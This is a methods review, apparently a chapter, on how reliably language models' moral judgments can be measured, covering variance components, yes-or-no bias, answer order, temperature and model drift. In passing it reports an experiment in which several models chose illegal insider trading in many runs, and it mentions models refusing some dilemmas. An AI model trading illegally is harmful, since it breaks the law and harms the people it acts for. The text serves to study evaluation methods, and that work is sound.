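Suppose a pilot finds variance components of 0.08 for dilemmas, 0.002 for templates, 0.03 for their interaction and 0.10 for sampling. The table gives the standard error, in percentage points, for several ways to allocate about 1,200 answers.

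| Dilemmas | Templates | Repeats | Overall rate | Rate for one dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 12 | 5.6 | 20 |
| 1,200 | 1 | 1 | 4.7 | 36 |
| 100 | 4 | 3 | 3.8 | 13 |
| 100 | 12 | 1 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 300 | 4 | 1 | 3.0 | 18 |
| 200 | 6 | 1 | 2.9 | 15 |

For a fixed number of dilemmas and answers, new templates are more useful than repeats for estimating both the overall rate and the model's leaning on particular dilemmas. A new template averages out sampling noise as well as a repeat does, and also averages out the effects of wording. If the dilemma component is large, adding dilemmas improves the estimate of the overall rate most, but with only one template the improvement soon stops because $\sigma^2_W$ never shrinks. For estimating the model's leaning on particular dilemmas, adding templates is better than adding dilemmas, which leaves fewer answers for each one.

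This advice is for estimating rates, though. A study of consistency itself needs at least two answers to each text to separate the interaction from sampling.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) works through a similar calculation with simulated data in which three models rate how appropriate 120 written requests are. Repeated runs with one model and one prompt had a median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93. But the *generalizability coefficient*, the share of variance due to real differences between the requests when prompts and models count as sources of error, was only 0.74. The two differ because a quirk of one prompt appears in every run, so alpha includes it in the signal. Using five runs instead of one raised the coefficient to 0.78, while spreading four calls over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88.

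Kishore also shows that the estimates can be very uncertain. With four prompts, the 95 percent interval for the general effect of a prompt was 0.016 to 0.996, too wide to be useful. The interval for the interaction between prompts and requests was much narrower, 0.041 to 0.068, because it used all 120 requests. The interaction matters most in consistency tests, so they are less affected by this uncertainty. For a steadier estimate of the general effect, Kishore recommends using six to ten paraphrases and having two experts confirm beforehand that they are equivalent.

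A coefficient can be high even when the differences between items aren't the ones the researcher wanted to measure. Kishore built a preference for longer requests into the simulated models, and it counted as signal because every model and prompt shared it. If a model condemned people in long stories more often than people in short ones, the dilemma component would include that difference too.

### What a small share of an average score means

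Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applies this approach to tests in which AI models act as judges of other models' answers. The model for a score is

$$Y = \mu + I + W + T + J + (IW) + (IJ) + (WJ) + (IT) + (WT) + H + E$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, and $I$, $W$, $T$ and $J$ are the effects of the item, the wording of the prompt, the temperature and the judge. The pairs in parentheses are interactions. The term $H$ covers more complicated interactions, and $E$ is again the variation between repeats. Messing treats items and wordings as samples from larger populations, but temperatures and judges as deliberate choices.

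One application used AILuminate, a test of whether chatbots respond safely to requests about subjects such as hate speech and self-harm. Three judges rated 141 responses from four models, using five versions of the instructions. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance, and disagreement between judges about particular responses accounted for another 16.7 percent. The wording of the instructions accounted for less than 0.5 percent.

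These are shares of the variance of the average score over the whole test, so a small share for wording doesn't mean that wording hardly affects an AI judge's verdicts. Each component has been divided by the number of things it averages over. Judge effects remain large because there were only three judges, while anything specific to a single response shrinks by a factor of 141 or more. Messing notes that noise between repeats and the leftover interactions were both large for individual items, yet each contributed less than 0.5 percent to the variance of the average.

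In the invented pilot above, the shares of variance for a single verdict differ greatly from those for an average. For a single verdict, sampling accounts for 47 percent of the variance, the interaction of dilemma and template for 14 percent, and the general effect of the template for 1 percent. For the average over 300 dilemmas, four templates and one repeat, the shares are about 10 percent for sampling, 3 percent for the interaction and 57 percent for the general effect of the template. Averaging almost removes the interaction, which measures whether individual verdicts depend on wording.

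The 0.5 percent figure also covers only shifts that a wording causes across all judges and responses. A further 12.4 percent came from the interaction between wording and judge, meaning that the wording of the instructions affected different judges' scores differently. Messing's result is therefore good evidence that rewording the instructions barely changes this panel's average safety score, but it does not show that single verdicts are stable.

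Wording can matter a great deal on an individual dilemma. In the insider-trading experiment, changes in wording alone moved DeepSeek V3.1's rate of illegal trading by 49.5 percentage points, according to Libert and colleagues. With 300 runs per text, sampling noise can explain almost none of that gap. If we pool the two most extreme wordings equally, the wording component of the variance is $0.495^2/4 = 0.061$. The total variance of a yes-or-no outcome can't exceed 0.25, so wording accounts for at least 24% of the total.

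Messing's main warning is that conventional standard errors make results look more precise than they are. In the safety test and another on political ideology, the conventional errors were 53 to 70 percent smaller than the corrected ones, so the confidence intervals should have been two to three times as wide. More data can make this worse, because the intervals keep narrowing around the result for one setup. Messing simulated studies with one judge and one prompt, using votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. Once the studies reached 2,000 comparisons, their 95 percent intervals contained the reference value only 78 percent of the time. In the pilot example, a researcher with 1,200 dilemmas and one template would calculate a standard error of 1.3 points when the real one is 4.7.

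Small pilots led to much the same recommendations as full runs eight times their size, so the remedy doesn't have to be expensive. For the safety test, using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each halved the standard error but cost nine times as much. Using all five prompts and repeating everything eight times cost 120 times as much as using one judge and one prompt, and reduced the error by only another 5 percent.

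One bad paraphrase can greatly inflate the share of variance attributed to wording. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, Messing found that the three components involving wording made up only 2.7 percent of the variance. That figure excludes a fifth prompt that left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many replies ran on until they were cut off. If Messing had kept that prompt and marked those replies wrong, the share would have been 70 percent.

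### Seeds and prompts in surveys of values

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, compared sampling and wording on questions about values, such as whether abortion is justifiable. They asked 12 models ten questions from a large international survey. To measure sampling, they sent one prompt with ten random seeds, which are numbers that determine the random draws. To measure wording, they used 30 introductions that told the model to answer as an ordinary person, in a neutral, friendly or combative tone. They then calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

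$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ is the standard deviation of the models' average answers to the question. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42 percent). In those cases, the model's own variation was larger than the typical difference between models, so a single answer is weak evidence of how its values compare with the others'.

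Nguyen and Ahmad add standard deviations to get a cautious upper limit, so the ratio is not a true split of variance. If the seed and prompt standard deviations were each 0.6 of the spread between models, the ratio would be 1.2, but adding the variances and taking the square root would give 0.85. For the open models, they also measured sampling variation at temperature 1 and prompt sensitivity at temperature 0, so the two figures describe different settings.

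Nguyen and Ahmad ran the commercial models at their default temperatures and took one answer per prompt, so the prompt figure for those models includes sampling noise. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a seed figure of zero on every question only because its interface doesn't accept a seed and Nguyen and Ahmad treated its output as deterministic. The 42 percent is a reasonable sign that such surveys are noisy, but the study doesn't reliably show how much of the noise comes from wording.

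A ratio for a whole question can also hide an unstable model. For the question of whether homosexuality is justifiable, the median ratio was a fairly low 0.57, partly because several models always gave the highest possible answer. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave an answer different from its reference answer under 25 of the 29 other prompts. Its answers had a standard deviation of 1.23 on a ten-point scale, so many of these changes were probably small.

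Rewording the instructions may change models' questionnaire answers more than their decisions in concrete situations. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) measured ten models' values with a standard questionnaire and with 15,000 multiple-choice questions about real situations from Reddit, where each answer option expressed a different value. Each task was run with five versions of the instructions. Scores varied across versions by 9.3 percent on the questionnaire and by 2.5 percent on the situations.

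These percentages are coefficients of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average), not shares of variance. The difference between them may have little to do with how the models respond to wording. The questionnaire has 40 items for ten values, so about four items determine each score. In the situations, each value appeared as an option about 6,000 times, so changes in individual choices had far more opportunity to cancel out. As with Messing's safety scores, the average can stay stable even when many decisions change. To compare the two tasks fairly, Huang and colleagues would need to report how often single answers changed between versions and how often they changed when the instructions stayed the same.

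## Separating the judgment from the answer format

A researcher can also reverse a moral question so that "yes" and "no" swap meanings while the story stays the same. A model with a settled judgment should then change its answer. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* that models tend to answer "no" to both versions.

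404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example in which you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. One version of the question is whether you leave the call to help, and the other is whether you stay on the call rather than help. A model that answers "no" to both contradicts itself, because the first "no" means staying and the second means leaving.

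Cheung and colleagues compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with people. According to 404 Media, the average gap between "yes" and "no" on everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit was 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 points for the models. Dolan (2025) writes in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that people did not show the bias, but 4.6 points is better described as a small effect than as none.

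The models also preferred inaction more strongly than people did. If a model is asked only whether to leave the call, a "no" could reflect either this preference or a lean towards answering "no". Also asking whether to stay distinguishes the two, because a model that prefers inaction will answer "yes" to staying, while a model that leans towards "no" will answer "no" again.

Both biases appeared in the chatbot version of Llama 3.1, but not in the version without chatbot training or in Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. This suggests that chatbot training caused them, at least in Llama. Braun's *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found the lean towards "no" beyond moral questions too, across several tasks in English, German and Polish, whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing. People tend to lean towards agreeing instead.

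### Three things in one answer

Suppose a question ends with "Answer only with yes or no", and the model answers "yes". That answer affirms what the question asked, uses the word "yes", and picks the option printed first. The model could favor any of these regardless of the dilemma. Flipping the question can't show which one it favors, because a "yes" to the flipped question still does all three.

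Models' answers to multiple-choice questions can also depend on how the options are labeled and ordered. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that relabeling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' answers. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments don't hold up.

*Unveiling the Bias Impact on Symmetric Moral Consistency of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2024) separated the effect of an action's letter from the effect of its position in 12 models, using the MoralChoice dilemmas. Each question listed two actions, A and B, on separate lines, and the researchers reordered the list in three ways. Swapping the actions changed each action's letter and line, swapping the letters changed only its letter, and swapping whole lines changed only its line. The score is the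 percentage of dilemmas on which the model chose the same action before and after the change.

| Model, on ambiguous dilemmas | Actions swapped | Letters swapped | Lines swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical model that always picks the first line | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Hypothetical model that always picks B | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemma-2b | 31.9 | 88.2 | 39.6 |
| Llama-2-13b | 18.7 | 10.7 | 90.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 87.6 | 87.9 | 86.3 |

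Llama-2-13b mostly picked B, and Gemma-2b's scores suggest that it picks by position. Either model could appear consistent if a researcher ran only a test on which its answering pattern scores well. Mixtral's scores vary little between tests, so they probably reflect its choices between actions.

Zhou and colleagues report an average consistency of 84.8 percent on clear dilemmas and 60.7 percent on ambiguous ones. Both figures are within about a point of the simple average of the three tests, so they include tests that a model can pass without reading the dilemma. When the actions were swapped, which penalizes both habits, the average on ambiguous dilemmas was only 51.6 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected from random answers. The models, which included GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, are now obsolete, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

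### Stance and bias

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Haonan Huang tested ten newer models on 20 dilemmas, 19 of them taken word for word from Cheung and colleagues' materials. Huang ran some models at several reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations and 1.35 million trials.

The basic test changes one word, from "Do you approve" of an act to "Do you oppose" it. Let $p_+$ be the probability that the model answers "yes" to the first question, and $p_-$ the probability that it answers "no" to the second. Both answers favor the act. The model's *stance* and its *bias* are then

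$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

A stance of 1 means the model always favors the act, and −1 means it never does. A positive bias means the model leans towards "yes", and a negative bias means it leans towards "no".

Suppose a model says "yes" 90 percent of the time when asked whether it approves of an act, and "no" 50 percent of the time when asked whether it opposes the act. Its stance is $0.9 + 0.5 - 1 = 0.4$ and its bias is $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$. A second model that gives the favorable answer to both questions 70 percent of the time would have the same stance but no bias. Someone who asked only whether the models approve would wrongly conclude that the first one favors the act more.

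A model that always answers "no" has $p_+ = 0$ and $p_- = 1$, so its stance is 0 and its bias is −1. A model that tosses a coin also has a stance of 0, but its bias is 0. The stance alone doesn't distinguish them, so researchers should report both numbers.

### Crossing the question with the format

Huang also reversed the order of the answers, so that the instruction read "no or yes", to separate the effect of the word from the effect of its position. With two verbs and two orders, each question has four versions. The average bias over the two orders measures the effect of the word, and half the difference in bias between them measures the effect of position.

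Without reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a bias of −0.74 toward "no" when "yes" was printed first. Averaged over both orders, the bias was −0.40. The remaining −0.34 came from position, because Haiku tended to choose whichever option came second. When "no" is printed first, this tendency favors "yes" and offsets most of the bias toward "no". By these figures, a test that used only that order would have found a bias of only about −0.06.

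Reversing the order still doesn't separate the word "yes" from the act of affirming, so Huang replaced the words with letters, telling the model to answer, for example, "A" for yes or "B" for no. Half of the versions assigned the letters the other way round. Crossing the verb, the assignment of letters and the printed order gives $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ versions. If a model still prefers whichever letter means "yes", the preference can't be due to the word or to a favorite letter or position.

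| Model, without reasoning | Bias with "yes or no" | Part from the word | Part from position | Preference for affirming, with letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.34 | +0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

The two Claude models' tendency to avoid answering "yes" almost disappears when letters replace the words "yes" and "no" as answer options, so they seem to avoid the word "yes" rather than the verdict it expresses.

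### A bias that the flipped question misses

GPT-5.6-Luna has the opposite pattern. It would pass an ordinary flipped-question test with a bias of −0.08, but it strongly preferred to affirm when it answered in letters. The published averages imply that Luna affirmed approving of the act 57 percent of the time and affirmed opposing the same act 85 percent of the time. These figures add up to 142 percent, when they would add up to 100 for a model that treats approving and opposing as opposites. The extra 42 points are the +0.42 in the table. The result was similar with the numerals 1 and 2 (+0.38) and with plus and minus signs (+0.39), so the preference doesn't depend on the letters A and B.

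Huang interprets this as a preference that the yes-or-no test conceals. If so, something must cancel the preference when Luna answers in words, such as an equally strong bias towards the word "no". Alternatively, the preference may appear only when the model has to translate its answer into a code. Both explanations predict the same answers to yes-or-no questions, because affirming always means saying "yes" in that format.

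The verbs may not be exact opposites either. Someone can approve of an act as the lesser evil and still oppose it in some sense, so they would truthfully affirm both. But this can't be the whole explanation, since the yes-or-no test used the same verbs and showed almost no bias.

A further experiment weakens the case that +0.42 is a fixed trait of Luna. Huang rewrote the whole question, rather than changing the verb, so that each version asked about a different course of action, much like the two questions about the roommate. Luna's preference for affirming with letters fell from +0.42 to +0.13, which is too small to distinguish from zero with so few dilemmas. Its yes-or-no answers shifted towards "no", from −0.03 to −0.29. In the two Claude models, the pull towards "no" grew, from −0.40 to −0.58 for Haiku and from −0.70 to −0.85 for Sonnet.

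These changes were far larger than the shifts in average stance when the same prompts were resent on later dates. The size of each component therefore depends on how the researcher flips the question, and for Luna, so does which component is largest. The experiment still shows that a model can look unbiased on one balanced test and heavily biased on another.

### Why easy dilemmas hide a bias

A strong stance limits how large the bias can be. Since no probability can exceed 1, the absolute values of $z$ and $b$ can add up to at most 1, so a model with a stance of 0.8 can't have a bias above 0.2, no matter how susceptible it is to the answer format. To compare models fairly, a researcher needs to estimate how strong each model's stance is on each dilemma, and that estimate should not come from the same yes-or-no answers.

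Huang therefore asked the models to rate how acceptable each course of action was, using 24 combinations of scale and wording. The average difference between the two courses' ratings, scaled to run from −1 to 1, is a second estimate of stance, $\theta$. This estimate also varied with the form of the question. In the median configuration, differences between repeated answers to the same question explained only about 10 percent of the variation between forms. The largest part of the rest depended on whether the models were asked what was acceptable, what was right or what one should do, which are not equivalent questions.

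The model for the yes-or-no answers is a logistic curve:

$$p_\pm = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \pm m)/s}}$$

*Susceptibility*, $m$, is how far the answer format shifts the model's stance in either direction. *Decisiveness*, $s$, determines how sharply the answers change as the stance moves away from zero. When $s$ is small, even a slight leaning produces almost the same verdict every time. Decisiveness is different from the sampling temperature, which was 1 for every configuration, while the fitted values of $s$ ranged from 0.03 to 0.95.

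With $m$ and $s$ both equal to 0.2, a dilemma with a stance of 0 has $p_+ = 0.73$ and $p_- = 0.27$, so the bias is 0.46. At a stance of 0.8, the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.95, and the bias is 0.04. The table compares this model with one that is a quarter as susceptible.

| Stance $\theta$ | Bias if $m = 0.2$ | Bias if $m = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
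| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

On any given dilemma, the more susceptible model has the larger bias. But if one researcher tested that model on easy dilemmas and another tested the less susceptible model on hard ones, the less susceptible model would seem three times as biased (0.12 against 0.04). A test set of easy dilemmas can make almost any model look robust. The low figure is accurate for easy dilemmas, but it doesn't predict the model's bias on hard ones.

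A bias near zero can therefore mean different things, as three of the configurations show. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of 18 dilemmas, where a susceptible model could easily have shown a bias. Its fitted susceptibility to the answer word was −0.03 (interval −0.12 to +0.09). Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three dilemmas, and in the fit its low bias results from a pull towards "no" and an opposing pull towards the first option. Claude Opus 5 with maximum reasoning was so decisive that its answers provide little evidence about its susceptibility.

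Huang calls GPT-5.4-mini "genuinely robust", but the fit measures only the effects of word and position. When the same configuration answered with letters, its preference for affirming was +0.22, about half of Luna's.

### Does the model predict anything new?

If $m$ and $s$ describe the model and not just the test set, they should predict its bias on new dilemmas. Huang tested this on Claude Haiku 4.5 with ten new dilemmas, half of them about AI. Huang fixed the predictions before reading any of Haiku's yes-or-no answers to the new dilemmas, using only the earlier fit and Haiku's ratings of those dilemmas.

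| | Predicted from $m$ and $s$ | Average on the earlier dilemmas | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull of the word | −0.44 | −0.40 | −0.49 |
| Pull of position | −0.37 | −0.33 | −0.32 |

The predictions are close, but the averages from the earlier dilemmas are also close, and they do better for position without needing a model. The two sets of dilemmas happened to be about equally hard for Haiku, so this was an easy test of whether the logistic model can correct for difficulty. Predictions for individual dilemmas were weak, with correlations of 0.20 for the word and 0.39 for position. The logistic curve explains well why bias shrinks as a stance becomes stronger, but it isn't reliable enough to correct the answer to a particular question.

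The main results also come from few dilemmas. Several Claude models refused two dilemmas about a vet, so Huang left these out of the main comparisons. That leaves at most 18 dilemmas for each contrast, and only 11 when Sonnet 4.5 answered in letters, because many of its replies didn't follow the required format. In simulations, the study's 95 percent intervals contained the true value about 90 percent of the time. This shortfall hardly matters for a bias of −0.70, but it does for components close to zero. The estimates for these dilemmas are precise because they come from 1.35 million trials, but that many trials doesn't make the dilemmas more representative.

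The dilemmas also come from published psychology research, and many are based on historical events, so the models may have seen them in training. This is less of a problem for comparing two formats within one model than for judging the model's moral views. But if a model holds firmer stances on familiar dilemmas than on new ones, the test would understate how much the format matters.

### Averaging over formats

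One remedy is to ask in every format and average the answers, as in the stance $z$, which averages over the two verbs. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) applies the same idea to a moral questionnaire with a six-point scale. The researchers ran each item twice, once with 1 as the low end of the scale and once with 1 as the high end, and reported the midpoint. They reported midpoints only for models that passed attention checks in both directions, since the midpoint means little if a model isn't responding to the questions.

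However, an average can describe a position that the model doesn't hold in any format. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) paired seven moral principles in every combination and asked five models which principle's violation was worse. They used six sets of violations, ranging from more to less severe, and presented each pair in both orders. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. For Grok, one reversal moved the principle whose violation had ranked worst from first to sixth of the seven.

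That figure probably overstates the effect of order on single choices. A ranking of seven principles depends on 21 comparisons, and a small shift in one close comparison can change the ranking. Many comparisons were close, since the models followed a single ranking at least 90 percent of the time on every pair in only 8 of 60 tests.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged the choices over all the sets and both orders, four of the five models seemed to have orderly and very similar rankings. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate tests. Some of the variation between tests may be reasonable, because the sets described different violations and a model could rank principles differently when the details change. That reason doesn't apply to differences within the reversed pairs, which contained the same violations.

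Averaging over formats is still better than choosing one, as long as the researcher also publishes the results for each format. Researchers can instead remove the answer code, as Huang did by having models state their decisions in their own words. Those decisions agreed well with both the ratings and the stance averaged over yes-or-no formats (median correlation 0.87 for each).

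## Temperature, decoding and repeated runs

A researcher can make a model look much more consistent just by lowering the temperature. The softmax function divides each token's score by the temperature $\tau$, so a lower $\tau$ favors the tokens that were already likely.

Suppose the model has to judge Dana with a single token that means either "wrong" or "not wrong". If the probability of "wrong" is $p$ at temperature 1, then at temperature $\tau$ it is

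$$p(\tau) = \frac{p^{1/\tau}}{p^{1/\tau} + (1-p)^{1/\tau}}$$

Halving the temperature to 0.5 squares the odds. For wording A, odds of 9 to 1 become 81 to 1, so the probability of "wrong" rises from 0.9 to 0.988. For B and D it rises from 0.8 to 0.941, and for C it falls from 0.3 to 0.155.

| Score for Dana | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate of modal verdicts, compared with A | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
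| Disagreement between answers to the same wording | 31% | 12.7% | 0% |
| Disagreement between answers to different wordings | 45.7% | 44.9% | 50% |
| Average entropy within wordings | 0.699 bits | 0.341 bits | 0 bits |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.183 bits | 0.460 bits | 0.811 bits |
| Sampling variance | 0.155 | 0.063 | 0 |
| Wording variance | 0.055 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Wording's share of the variance | 26% | 66% | 100% |

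Lowering the temperature makes repeated answers to the same wording more alike, but it can also widen the differences in answer probabilities between wordings. Greedy decoding therefore hides how close the probabilities are without removing the effects of wording. It can even exaggerate those effects. If rewording a yes-or-no question lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.51 to 0.49, the answer changes from "yes" to "no".

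Kappa for repeated runs also depends on temperature. If a model at temperature 1 answers "wrong" with probability 0.2 on half the dilemmas and 0.8 on the other half, kappa is 0.36. It rises to 0.78 at temperature 0.5 and to 1 at temperature zero.

The formula for $p(\tau)$ applies only to single-token verdicts. If the model writes an explanation first, temperature affects every token of the explanation, and even the most likely verdict can change.

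### Experiments that varied the temperature

The Dana example suggests that lowering the temperature should make answers to identical questions more consistent but do little for answers to paraphrases. Bonagiri and colleagues found this pattern in 2024 using 500 moral questions, with answers collected either to the same text five times or to five paraphrases. Raising the temperature lowered consistency on identical questions and barely changed it on paraphrases. They concluded that moral consistency is an intrinsic property of a model and doesn't depend on temperature. But in the Dana example, disagreement between wordings stays almost the same because random variation decreases while the effect of wording increases, and the two changes nearly cancel out. The same could have happened in their experiment.

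Temperature can also change what a model usually does. In the insider-trading experiment, Libert and colleagues varied it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with 300 runs per model at each step. DeepSeek V3.1 traded illegally in 5.3 percent of runs at temperature zero, so a test at that setting alone would have missed that it did so in 53.3 percent of runs at 0.6. Its rate fell again at higher temperatures. Qwen3's rate rose from 1.7 percent to about 30 percent. Mistral Small 3.2's rate stayed between 59 and 76 percent, declining slightly as the temperature rose.

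The single-token formula can't explain DeepSeek's results, because under that formula any rate below 50 percent rises steadily towards 50 percent as the temperature increases and never falls. The models probably wrote some text before deciding, so temperature would have affected the reasons they gave as well as the decision.

Repeated batches differed by 3 to 10 percentage points, and lowering the temperature didn't reduce that variation. Chance alone would produce roughly that much. If the true rate is 50 percent, the highest and lowest of six batches of 300 runs will typically differ by about 7 points.

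Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EMNLP*, found much weaker effects when they asked 14 models to play teachers and varied the temperature from 0 to 1. Personality scores and human experts' ratings of the maturity of moral reasoning changed little, though some models' rates of harmful responses changed erratically. However, the researchers based the personality scores on the most common of ten answers to each item, then rounded the averages to the nearest half point. For one-token answers, the most common answer shouldn't depend on temperature, so this method removes most of the effect the researchers were trying to measure.

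### A score with no upper limit

Some scores become infinite at temperature zero. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, had 15 models answer a 30-item moral questionnaire while playing each of 100 characters. Each model rated every item ten times on a scale from 0 to 5, at temperature 0.1. They defined robustness as

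$$R = \frac{1}{\bar\sigma}$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the repeated ratings, averaged over all characters and items. As the temperature approaches zero, $\bar\sigma$ does too, so $R$ grows without limit. If we apply the formula to Dana's four wordings, $R$ is 2.6 at temperature 1, 4.2 at 0.5 and about 240 at 0.1, all for the same model.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 108, roughly 33 times the score of the least robust models. That ratio also depends on the temperature. If one model gives its preferred verdict with probability 0.9 at temperature 1 and another does so with probability 0.8, the first is 1.3 times as robust by this formula. At temperature 0.1, it is 58 times as robust.

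The ranking of models by robustness may be more reliable than the ratios between their scores. For five OpenAI models, Costa and colleagues could calculate robustness at any temperature from the token probabilities. The gaps between the models widened as the temperature fell, but their order stayed the same. The paper's other score, susceptibility, measures how much the average ratings differ between characters, and it changed less with temperature.

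For single-token verdicts, a researcher can use probabilities measured at temperature 1 to calculate the probabilities at lower temperatures. Greedy answers don't contain enough information to recover the temperature 1 probabilities.

### Greedy and sampled answers to a survey

Greedy decoding can also change conclusions about whose values a model shares. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) asked four small open models 143 questions from the World Values Survey and compared their answers with those of people in several countries. Libovický put all answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged the squared differences between the model's average answer and the human average. By this measure, the United States and Britain differ by 0.009, and Germany and Iran by 0.069.

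When Mistral gave its reasons before each answer, its distance from the American public was 0.188 with greedy decoding and 0.022 with sampling at temperature 0.7. Greedy decoding made it seem further from Americans than Iranians are, while sampling put it about as close to Americans as some Western countries are to one another. The closest model also changed, from Llama 3 with greedy decoding to Mistral with sampling.

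Greedy decoding gave a larger distance than sampling in all eight comparisons with American data, though one of the differences was tiny. This may be partly because an average over varied answers tends to be near the middle of the scale, as many human averages are, while a single greedy answer can be at either end. The smaller distance is therefore weak evidence that sampled answers express values closer to human ones.

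In Libovický's tests, a stable estimate of the squared distance required about 100 samples, and a stable estimate of the Kullback-Leibler divergence required several hundred. Most of the earlier studies Libovický reviewed used between one and ten. The tests compared models with a population, and a study of flip rates may need fewer samples.

### Why temperature zero isn't repeatable

In the insider-trading experiment, greedy decoding did not always give the same output for the same text. If it had, each model would have traded illegally in either all or none of its runs at temperature zero. DeepSeek did so in 5.3 percent of its runs, or about 16 of 300. At least 24 percent of Mistral's runs differed from the rest.

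The variation comes from rounding, which depends on the order in which the server adds numbers. In an example from Thinking Machines, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

That order changes with the batch size, the number of requests the server handles together, so the same question can produce slightly different token scores at busy and quiet times. Greedy answers can also change with the type and number of processors and the precision of the stored numbers, according to research that *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) summarizes.

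These differences matter only when the two highest scores are nearly tied, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. If rounding shifts the log-odds of a one-token verdict by 0.01, the greedy verdict can change only when the probability of "wrong" is between about 0.4975 and 0.5025. A long answer has many more near-ties, and one different word early on can lead to a different argument. When Thinking Machines sent a model the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero, it returned 80 different texts. Many may have meant the same thing, so the count doesn't measure how often a verdict would change.

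Thinking Machines got 1,000 identical answers after rewriting the software to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This slowed the software by about 61.5 percent, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). *LLM-42* (2026) proposes reducing the slowdown by enforcing repeatability only for the requests that need it. People who use a company's hosted model usually can't choose either option.

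*The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a random seed fixes the random draws but not the effects of rounding and batching, so runs with the same seed can still give different answers. Above temperature zero, random sampling usually has a much larger effect than rounding, so a researcher who collects many samples at temperature 1 can mostly ignore rounding. A researcher who takes a single greedy answer can't tell whether another answer was nearly as likely.

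### Models that change under the same name

A test repeated a month later may not run on the same model. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes how companies can change a model's weights, safety rules or the software that runs it without changing the name researchers use to request it.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) report the broadest measurement of such changes. They monitored 189 hosted versions of models from ten providers for more than four months. Every hour, they sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply. These probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared averages over neighboring 24-hour periods and flagged only very large shifts.

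They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per hosted model per year. If changes were spread evenly, a month-long study of one model would have about a 7 percent chance of including a change, and a study of ten models about a 50 percent chance. But the rates varied widely, from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to none among OpenAI's 19 models. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with openly available weights, even though anyone can download a fixed copy of those models.

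None of the providers the researchers contacted confirmed the details of a change, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The method can detect a single small step of further training, and one of the changes it found was probably only a relabeling of tokens. The results therefore show how often something about a hosted model changes, which is probably more often than its moral verdicts change.

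Larger changes in behavior also happen. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. The model's name had not changed, but the balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed.

To detect such changes, a researcher needs to know how often the unchanged model gives different answers to the same question. Kaplan measures this noise floor with a *null test*. In research that Kaplan cites, 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave inconsistent answers to 2.8 and 7.0 percent of repeated questions, respectively. A later difference of that size would not be evidence that the model had changed.

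Drift in the model can also look like an effect of wording if a researcher collects all the answers to wording A in one week and all those to wording C a month later. Asking the wordings in random order avoids this. Repeating some of the first questions at the end can reveal whether the model has changed.

### What a study should record

Readers can't interpret a consistency score without knowing the temperature and the number of samples per wording. They also need any other sampling settings, such as a rule that excludes unlikely tokens, and the reasoning setting, since longer reasoning is another source of variation. If the interface to a reasoning model doesn't let users set the temperature, the study should report that.

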